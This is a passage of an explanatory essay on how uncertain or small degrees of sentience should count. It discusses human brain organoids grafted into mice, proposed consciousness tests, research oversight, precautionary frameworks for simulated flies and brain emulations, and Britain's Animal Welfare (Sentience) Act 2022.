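Pașca says you can't tell from looking at the mice that large parts of their brains are missing. This fits the earlier evidence from rats without a cortex. Closer testing found differences in coordination and working memory.

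Researchers disagree about how far the graft became part of the mouse's brain. Pașca says the graft formed functional connections throughout the nervous system. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, the organoid researcher Simon Schäfer accepts the anatomical evidence but says the study doesn't document functional integration well. Mouse neurons connect to the graft and the graft's fibres reach the mouse's deeper structures, but this doesn't prove that the mouse uses the graft. The graft's activity also looks more like that of developing tissue than of a mature cortex. Moritz Helmstaedter, who studies brain wiring, says nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid reproduces properties of a human brain or only resembles one superficially.

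The mice grew for only six months, so the human tissue was about as mature as that of a six-month fetus. Pașca gives this as a reason no new abilities appeared. But many researchers think experience becomes possible around this age. Someone who agrees can't use the graft's age alone to dismiss the possibility that it supports experience, and would have to rely on its missing layers and on how little the rest of the brain seems to use it.

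The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) explains that the researchers used the mice to study how a lack of oxygen, which can cause cerebral palsy, affects developing human brain tissue. Researchers can't do that experiment on a human fetus, and an organoid in a dish has no blood supply to interrupt.

### Distress that nobody can see

Merker would expect all three groups of mice to be sentient, because all three have an intact brainstem. Most other researchers also think that ordinary mice feel pain, so the main question about the grafted mice is how removing the cortex and adding human tissue changed what they feel. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, suggests that a grafted mouse might suffer more than before, might suffer as much but lose the usual ways of showing it, or might have an unfamiliar kind of experience that nobody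 knows how to interpret.

The tests with heat and touch can't distinguish these possibilities, because a mouse can pull its foot away by reflex. Mice also grimace when in pain, but their expressions may be unreliable here too. In 2010 Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues found that damage to part of the insula, a region of the cortex, made mice in pain grimace less, though they writhed as much as before. These mice may have minded the pain less, or minded it just as much but shown it less. A calm face on a mouse with almost no cortex could likewise mean either.

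The grafted mice may already have shown distress. As Lavazza reports, Nita Farahany and Anil Seth point out that these mice avoided the centre of the dark chamber more than either comparison group and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers conventionally treat both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety.

The avoidance doesn't fit the idea that the graft partly repairs the mouse. A partial repair should put the grafted mice between the other two groups, as it did for their overall behaviour, but on this measure they were further from normal than mice with no graft. The human tissue may have made them more anxious, the operation may have had some lasting effect, or the graft may interfere with movement in a way that looks like anxiety. Researchers could test these explanations by temporarily silencing the graft. If the mice then spent as long in the centre as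 the others, the graft's activity would probably be the cause. If an anti-anxiety drug had the same effect, that would strengthen the case that they had been anxious.

Farahany and Seth want researchers to check such animals at preset intervals, and oversight committees to be able to pause or stop a study if the usual signs of distress become less reliable. This seems sensible, since the graft keeps growing after the committee has approved the experiment. Lavazza would also count harms outside the main experiment. The team gave the mice extra food, anaesthesia and pain relief, but killed most of their littermates with a normal cortex to keep them from competing for resources.

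If the graft is poorly connected to the rest of the brain, it could also have experiences that never affect what the mouse does. Nothing suggests that this happened, and surgically isolated human cortex seems to fall into something like deep sleep. But if it did happen, even perfect measures of the mouse's welfare would not detect it.

The size of a mouse's head limits what the graft can become. Pașca says transplanting organoids into a larger-brained animal closer to humans would be much more problematic, and that he doesn't see a justification for doing it in monkeys at this point. His reason is about human-like abilities, but a graft could make a mouse more miserable without making it any more like a person.

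### The eight tests

Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene have proposed a way to look directly for signs of consciousness in organoids. Their article appeared in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026, according to Weiler (2026) in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*. Melloni doesn't think today's organoids are conscious, but she wants tests to be ready before the question becomes urgent.

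The proposal consists of eight tests of varying difficulty, based on the same idea as the local-global test that researchers have given to babies, but with electrical pulses instead of sounds. Researchers would repeat a sequence of pulses until the organoid could have learned it, then change the sequence and record how the neurons respond. According to 5-tv.ru, it is particularly important whether the tissue responds when an expected pulse doesn't arrive. Such a response requires some trace of what should have come next, whereas a new pulse could set off a response simply because it is new.

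Even so, very simple tissue can respond when an expected stimulus is missing. In 2007 Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and colleagues showed regular flashes of light to retinas removed from salamanders and mice. When the flashes stopped, the cells fired at about the time the next flash was due. In 2010 Hope Johnson, Anubhuthi Goel and Dean Buonomano showed that cortex in a dish can learn timing too. They trained slices of rat cortex with pairs of stimuli a fixed time apart, and the timing of the slices' later activity reflected that interval. Hardly anyone thinks a retina in a dish is conscious, so passing the easier tests would be little evidence of consciousness, though the harder tests may require much more than these tissues can do.

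Hakwan Lau and colleagues raise a broader doubt, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* When experimenters hide a picture from someone to compare responses to seen and unseen pictures, they usually also weaken the brain's processing of it. The brain responses that researchers treat as signs of consciousness may therefore be signs that the brain is processing the picture well. If so, an organoid that passed all eight tests would have shown only that it processes pulses well.

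A failure would also be hard to interpret, as it is with babies. An organoid might fail because the electrodes were in the wrong place, or it might feel something without being able to learn a sequence, especially if integrated information theory is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that a particular organoid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and that a conscious organoid would pass a test for consciousness half the time and an unconscious one a tenth of the time. Passing would raise the chance to about 1 in 200, and failing would lower it to about 1 in 1,800. The increase would justify a closer look, which is roughly what Melloni and Dehaene propose for an organoid that shows the right responses in several tests.

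Researchers could learn more from a pass by also giving the tests to organoids modelled on the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to consciousness. If those passed as often as organoids modelled on the cortex, the tests would probably be detecting something other than consciousness. An organoid that responded to a broken pattern might also be conscious of the pulses without finding them good or bad, as we might be of a grey wall. Researchers would need a separate test for whether any of its experience was good or bad.

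### Who decides what researchers may do

Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues asked in *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue* (2018) whether laboratory-grown tissue that seemed to have experiences would deserve any of the protections that people and animals have in research. There is still no general answer. In the United States, one kind of committee protects human research subjects and another protects laboratory animals, but an organoid in a dish is neither. Some universities also have committees for stem cell research. These committees all review proposals one at a time, so none is well placed to notice when many small advances in different laboratories add up to something new.

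The main professional guidelines, published by the International Society for Stem Cell Research, call for extra expert review and continued monitoring when researchers transplant human organoids into animals after birth, as Pașca's team did. But the Asilomar Conference notes that the society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and that sentience may be outside its expertise.

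According to *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026), China's 2025 national guidelines require researchers to check for consciousness by several methods and to limit the proportion of human cells in an animal. These checks are only as reliable as the methods used, and a negative result could be worse than no result if people take it as proof that the tissue feels nothing.

The participants at Asilomar agreed that someone should monitor the field continuously, that researchers should communicate better with the public, and that guidance should anticipate problems, but they didn't agree on a new organisation. Some proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethics review. For example, an assembloid with ten million neurons and a working sensory input might require one. The advantage of such rules is that a committee can apply them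 without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true.

Donors also have an interest in these rules. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports Farahany's concern about asking donors for broad permission to use their cells. Organoids can live for 1,000 days or more, so someone who gives skin cells for an autism study can't easily foresee where the tissue will end up. Neurons are also becoming a commercial product. Cortical Labs has sold a machine containing living human neurons since March 2025, and F-News reports that remote access to it started at about $300 a week.

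In the Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, a working group asks for best-practice guidance that includes a shared definition of sentience and a list of features that might indicate it. The UK alliance announced in October 2026 could take on this work. If the alliance adopted the definition from the Pong experiment, almost every dish of neurons would count as sentient, and researchers would soon learn to ignore the word. A definition that required recognisable signs of distress would exclude every organoid in a dish, including any that could feel.

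## How a small or uncertain degree of sentience should count in decisions

Suppose two patients need the same minor procedure. Tom has been unresponsive since a brain injury, and his doctors think there is a 1 per cent chance that he can feel anything. If he can, his pain will be 100 on a hundred-point scale. Sara is awake, but an earlier injection has left the area almost numb, so she will certainly feel a pain of 1. We can compare them by multiplying the chance of pain by its intensity:

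Tom: 0.01 × 100 = 1

Sara: 1 × 1 = 1

Sara and Tom have the same expected pain, but the doctors should treat them differently. A mild painkiller that takes one point off any pain would remove all of Sara's. It would at best reduce Tom's from 100 to 99, so its expected benefit to him is only 0.01 points.

Tom needs a full anaesthetic if he feels pain and none if he doesn't. Suppose the anaesthetic's side effects are as bad as 0.8 points of pain. A brain scan could show whether he feels pain, and its drawbacks are equivalent to 0.1 points. Giving him the anaesthetic without a scan has drawbacks of 0.8 points. If he is scanned first and given the anaesthetic only if he needs it, the average is 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.11 points, where 0.01 is the chance that he feels pain. Tom should therefore have the scan. Sara doesn't need one because her doctors already know that she feels pain.

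A simulated fly is much more like Tom. It probably feels nothing, but we have no particular reason to think any pain it did feel would be faint. But Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, argues that a realistic digital emulation would be "orders of magnitude less conscious" than a biological brain. Someone who was sure of this would treat the woman's copy like Sara, and look for cheap ways to ease a faint pain instead of paying for tests.

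### Three rules for acting before anyone knows

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, as BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports it, we should act as if an emulation may have "the same mental properties" as the brain it copies, and give it the care the original would deserve. A researcher with an emulated mouse then only needs to know what she would be allowed to do to a living mouse, and can decide without a theory of consciousness.

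The rule is easy to follow, but it protects an emulation only as well as people protect the original. Birch makes a similar objection to Susan Schneider's proposal that AI systems which may be conscious should have the same legal protection as other sentient beings. In a country that gives laboratory rats no protection, equal treatment would give the AI none either. The principle of analogy also applies only to emulations, so it gives little guidance about a connectome model that leaves out most of the animal.

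Birch classifies systems without trying to settle whether they are sentient. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. He calls it an "investigation priority" if the evidence falls short of that standard but more research could change that, and human activity affects the system. In his view, adult insects are sentience candidates, while insect larvae, spiders and roundworms are investigation priorities.

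He gives no minimum probability. On a scale that British officials use, "realistic possibility" means a chance of at least 40 per cent, which he considers too demanding. But he also thinks that being unable to rule sentience out isn't enough, because at present nobody can conclusively rule it out for anything.

Once experts have identified a sentience candidate, Birch would have a panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens decide what to do about it. They would check that a precaution is ethically permissible, reduces the risk enough, imposes no more harm than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we handle other risks. Birch gives the public this job because scientists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell, 2025) points out that most people agree we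 shouldn't take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but the practical consequences depend on what counts as excessive. Birch deliberately leaves that open, so nobody can work out in advance what a panel would decide.

He thinks that if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse produced the behaviour that made the living animal a sentience candidate, the emulation should be a candidate too. A perfect emulation of a roundworm wouldn't be one, since the worm itself isn't. Because technology can change faster than law, he also wants regulation to run ahead of current risks. Companies would need a licence if their work created even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate.

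In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that we should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they use one in a thousand as the threshold. A chance that small can still matter, since most people would think it wrong to do something for fun that had a one in a thousand chance of killing a bystander. But the consideration can be slight, and a being that only just passes the threshold might deserve only an easy precaution.

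### Comparing a fly's pain with a human's

We can't work out from these rules how much a fly's pain matters compared with a human's, if the fly feels pain at all. The simplest method is to weight pain by the number of neurons. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a fly's pain would count for roughly 1/600,000 as much as a human's.

By the same method, an African elephant, with about 257 billion neurons, would count as much as three humans. The cerebellum contains nearly all of an elephant's neurons and about four-fifths of ours. Birch notes that people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Counting neurons would imply that their pain matters only a fifth as much as other people's. Counting only neurons in the cortex would give a fly no weight at all, because insects don't have a cortex.

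Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to do better by estimating welfare ranges. A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst that a being can feel. Bob Fischer led the project, which published its main estimates in 2023. The team assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and then worked roughly as follows:

1. They listed more than 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as play, anxiety-like behaviour and some kinds of learning.
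2. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.
3. They turned the results into welfare ranges using several models, because nobody knows how much each trait should count. Some models gave more weight to traits connected with pleasure and pain, and one used neuron counts.
4. They combined the models and adjusted the results for the chance that the species feels nothing.

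A human has a welfare range of 1 on their scale.

| Animal | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Honeybee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

If we take the median literally, 77 black soldier flies feeling the worst pain they can is about as bad as one human feeling the worst pain a human can. But the interval for shrimp runs from zero to more than a human, so the estimates are much less precise than their decimals suggest. They are still useful as a check on neuron counts, because the best-known attempt to look at other evidence doesn't support the common assumption that a fly's pain must be hundreds of thousands of times less important than ours.

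The adjusted figures also combine the probability of feeling with its strength, which we should keep apart, as the cases of Tom and Sara show. A fly's 0.013 could come from a small chance of fairly strong feeling or from a large chance of very weak feeling. Anyone deciding what to do about flies would need the two numbers separately. For a simulated fly, they would also need a new probability, because we can't tell from its traits whether software feels. If it felt anything, the method would give a good emulation the same range as a living fly, since both would show the same traits.

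### Does equal pain count equally?

Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. He accepts that the same treatment can hurt some animals more than others. A slap that would hurt a baby may hardly bother a horse, because a horse has thicker skin. But in his view, hitting the horse hard enough to cause it the same pain is just as bad, unless the cases differ in other ways.

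Shelly Kagan disagrees in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks moral status comes in degrees, and that beings with more sophisticated minds have more of it. A mouse's pain would then count for less than a person's equally intense pain. Moral status is separate from welfare range, which concerns how much an animal can feel. On Kagan's view, a fly could count for less both because it feels less and because what it does feel matters less.

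Kagan's view fits how most people behave, but it is hard to see why being unable to plan for next year would make a burn less awful. Mental sophistication seems more relevant to death. The woman had plans that death would ruin, while a fly probably has none. Singer also thinks that this can make killing a person worse, and we can accept that while still counting equal pains equally.

Whichever view is right, it shouldn't matter that somebody built the being. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* holds that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came into existence. An accurate copy of the woman would have all her mental abilities, so if it is sentient, Kagan's view gives no reason to rank it below her.

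### What changes when a mind can be copied

The time and food needed to raise living animals limit how many a laboratory can hurt, but with software the only limit is the cost of computing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour, so a million would cost at least $20 billion an hour. Fly models are far cheaper because each runs on an ordinary computer.

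People disagree about whether a million copies of a fly would feel a million times as much pain as one. Some think there is only one experience if every copy runs the same program with the same inputs, as with the simulated man who undergoes the same ten seconds of torture repeatedly. This doubt doesn't apply if each fly meets different smells and obstacles, because their experiences, if they had any, would differ.

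When we consider how long an emulation is in pain, we should count the time that passes for the emulation, not the time on the laboratory clock. The same forum estimate has human emulations running at up to five times the speed of a living brain, so an emulation left in pain for an hour could experience five hours of it. If the emulation ran a hundred times slower than a brain, it would experience 36 seconds of pain in that hour. Gizmodo reports a talk in which Sandberg asked whether human emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can interact properly with everyone else.

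Pausing a program stops any pain at once and, unlike killing an animal, can be undone. That makes it a very good precaution when nobody knows whether the program feels. But if engineers pause an emulation in agony and restart it a year later, the agony resumes where it stopped, unless they restore a backup made before the pain began.

Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity. If someone destroys an emulation and restores it from yesterday's backup, it loses a day of memories. He calls this a partial death and thinks it may not be so bad. A simulated fly has few memories and probably no plans, so deleting it painlessly seems much less serious than subjecting it to an hour of simulated burning.

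The people in charge of an emulation have enormous power over it. Anyone with access to the computer could erase it or change its mental states, and could copy it without its ever finding out. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) compares an emulation to a very small child, who depends on others to survive. A child outgrows this dependence, but an emulation with an adult's mind could remain this vulnerable for as long as it exists.

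### A million simulated flies

Suppose a laboratory tests insect repellents on a million simulated flies, each in slightly different surroundings. The models are much like today's, and the tests activate the counterparts of heat-detecting neurons. The middle estimate of the chance that such a model feels anything was 0.15 per cent. Suppose also that, if the flies do feel, the heat hurts each of them a twentieth as much as a bad burn hurts a person.

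The expected pain is

1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.05 = 75 people with bad burns.

But since the models almost certainly either all feel pain or none do, there is a 99.85 per cent chance that none of them is in pain and a 0.15 per cent chance that their combined pain equals that of 50,000 burned people. The laboratory is in the same position as Tom's doctors, so it should be willing to pay for research that would change the estimate.

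The table compares these models with faithful emulations that behave just as living flies do.

| Rule | Models like today's | Faithful emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | The rule doesn't clearly apply | Treat them like a million living flies |
| Birch | Probably not sentience candidates, but the laboratory might still need a licence | Sentience candidates, so a citizens' panel should consider precautions |
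| Sebo and Long | Some consideration, because 0.15 per cent is just above the threshold | More consideration, because the chance is higher |
| Singer, with the numbers above | The flies' expected pain counts as much as 75 people's | It counts for more, because the chance is higher |
| Kagan, if a fly has a tenth of a person's status | It counts as much as 7.5 people's | It also counts for more |

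Sandberg's rule would do little for the faithful emulations in practice, because the British law on animal experiments covers only living vertebrates and cephalopods, and researchers can already do almost anything they like to a fruit fly. The result of applying Sebo and Long's threshold depends heavily on the estimated probability of sentience. At the sceptical estimate of 1 in 50,000, today's models would fall far below the threshold and the laboratory could ignore them.

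Birch's approach seems the most useful because it gives the laboratory obligations without anyone having to agree on a number. He tentatively suggests that a code of practice could require companies to justify the work to an independent panel, disclose how many artificial sentience candidates they are producing, and immediately publish any behaviour that would suggest sentience in an animal. A laboratory that had to justify its work might find that it could test most of its repellents without activating the heat neurons.

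### Tiny chances multiplied by huge numbers

If we multiply the chance of sentience by the number of minds, a large enough number can outweigh anything. Suppose a company runs a trillion simulated flies, and we accept the sceptic's 1 in 50,000 chance that they feel anything. The expected pain is then as bad as that of a million people with bad burns. It seems absurd that hospitals should lose their funding to programs that almost certainly feel nothing.

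A threshold solves only part of this problem. Sebo and Long could ignore the trillion flies if they accepted the sceptic's estimate, but if the chance of sentience rose to 0.15 per cent, the flies would count again and the numbers would be even more extreme. A threshold also creates a strange jump, since the laboratory's million flies would count as much as 55 burned people at 0.11 per cent but for nothing at 0.09 per cent.

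Birch wants policy to ignore theories that have too little evidence behind them, however many beings those theories would protect. There are countless unlikely theories, and they have incompatible implications. If we consider a one in a billion chance that simulated flies suffer whenever the simulation runs, we should also consider an equal chance that they enjoy it, which would be a reason to run more simulations. This conflict is a good reason not to act on pure speculation, but it doesn't help us decide what to do about a chance that rests on real evidence, such as the evidence about living insects.

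Software allows a more practical reply. Protecting a trillion living insects would be enormously expensive, but a trillion copies run the same program, so a programmer who disconnects the heat neurons once disconnects them in every copy. The cost of a precaution therefore needn't grow with the number of flies. We can give weight to that number without giving up anything as important as a hospital, at least while precautions of this kind are available.

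### What caution can cost

Caution can also lead to deaths. Surgeons take organs from brain-dead donors whose hearts are still beating. A few theories imply that living tissue can feel without a working brain, and if courts acted on them, the surgeons would have to stop and patients waiting for transplants would die. Birch thinks the courts are right to disregard such theories.

Caution about simulations could also harm animals, because simulations might replace some experiments on them. On the middle estimates, a living fly has a 30 per cent chance of feeling anything and a model has a 0.15 per cent chance. If a sentient model would suffer as much as a sentient fly, replacing one living fly with 200 simulated ones leaves the expected suffering unchanged. A million simulated flies would therefore reduce expected suffering if they replaced more than 5,000 living ones. But simulations are so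 cheap that researchers might run thousands of them in place of ten living flies, which would increase expected suffering.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the idea deserves discussion, because preventing an explosion of suffering is much easier than reversing one. But he points out that a ban could block work that might spare living animals. Licensing is less drastic, and under his test of reasonable necessity a panel should prefer it if it would reduce the risk enough.

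Chomanski doubts that licences or review boards would work well, because the people running them would also sometimes be selfish or ignorant. America's Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover farm animals or the rats and mice that researchers use most, so a law for emulated animals might also leave out those that most needed protection. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but he admits that it would also give them a reason to want abuse to happen.

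Human emulations could create a different problem if early copies of the woman came out badly damaged. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg warns that if it is wrong to switch off a human patient in the same condition, it is wrong to switch off the copy. Engineers could end up with many emulated patients who use a lot of resources and have no realistic hope of a cure. Pausing them would save those resources and stop any pain, but the engineers might never restart them, which would be hard to distinguish from letting them die.

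### The line in British law

Whether Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers an animal depends on its species. The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, along with cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters. The government's original bill covered only vertebrates. Ministers added the other two groups after the 2021 report by Birch and colleagues.

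The Act draws a simpler line than the evidence does. Birch now counts crabs, lobsters and their closer relatives as sentience candidates, but classes a suborder that includes many farmed prawns as an investigation priority. The Act covers all of these animals, so officials don't have to tell one kind of prawn from another. It leaves out insects, although a review found that adult flies met six of the eight criteria for pain, and even true crabs had met only five. The government hadn't asked Birch's team about insects, and the review of flies came out after the Act had passed.

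The Act also has limited legal effect. It set up a committee that can report on whether the government has properly considered how a policy might harm animals' welfare, and a minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act doesn't make boiling a lobster alive a crime. Birch wrote in 2024 that other rules arguably made this illegal already, but were too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that legal protection should cover more than pain. It uses the five dimensions of animal consciousness that Birch and colleagues proposed in 2020 to work out what else matters to each kind of animal.

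A minister can add more invertebrates to the Act by regulation, so insects could gain its protection without a new law. Parliament would have to pass new legislation to protect software, even if the software faithfully emulated an octopus.
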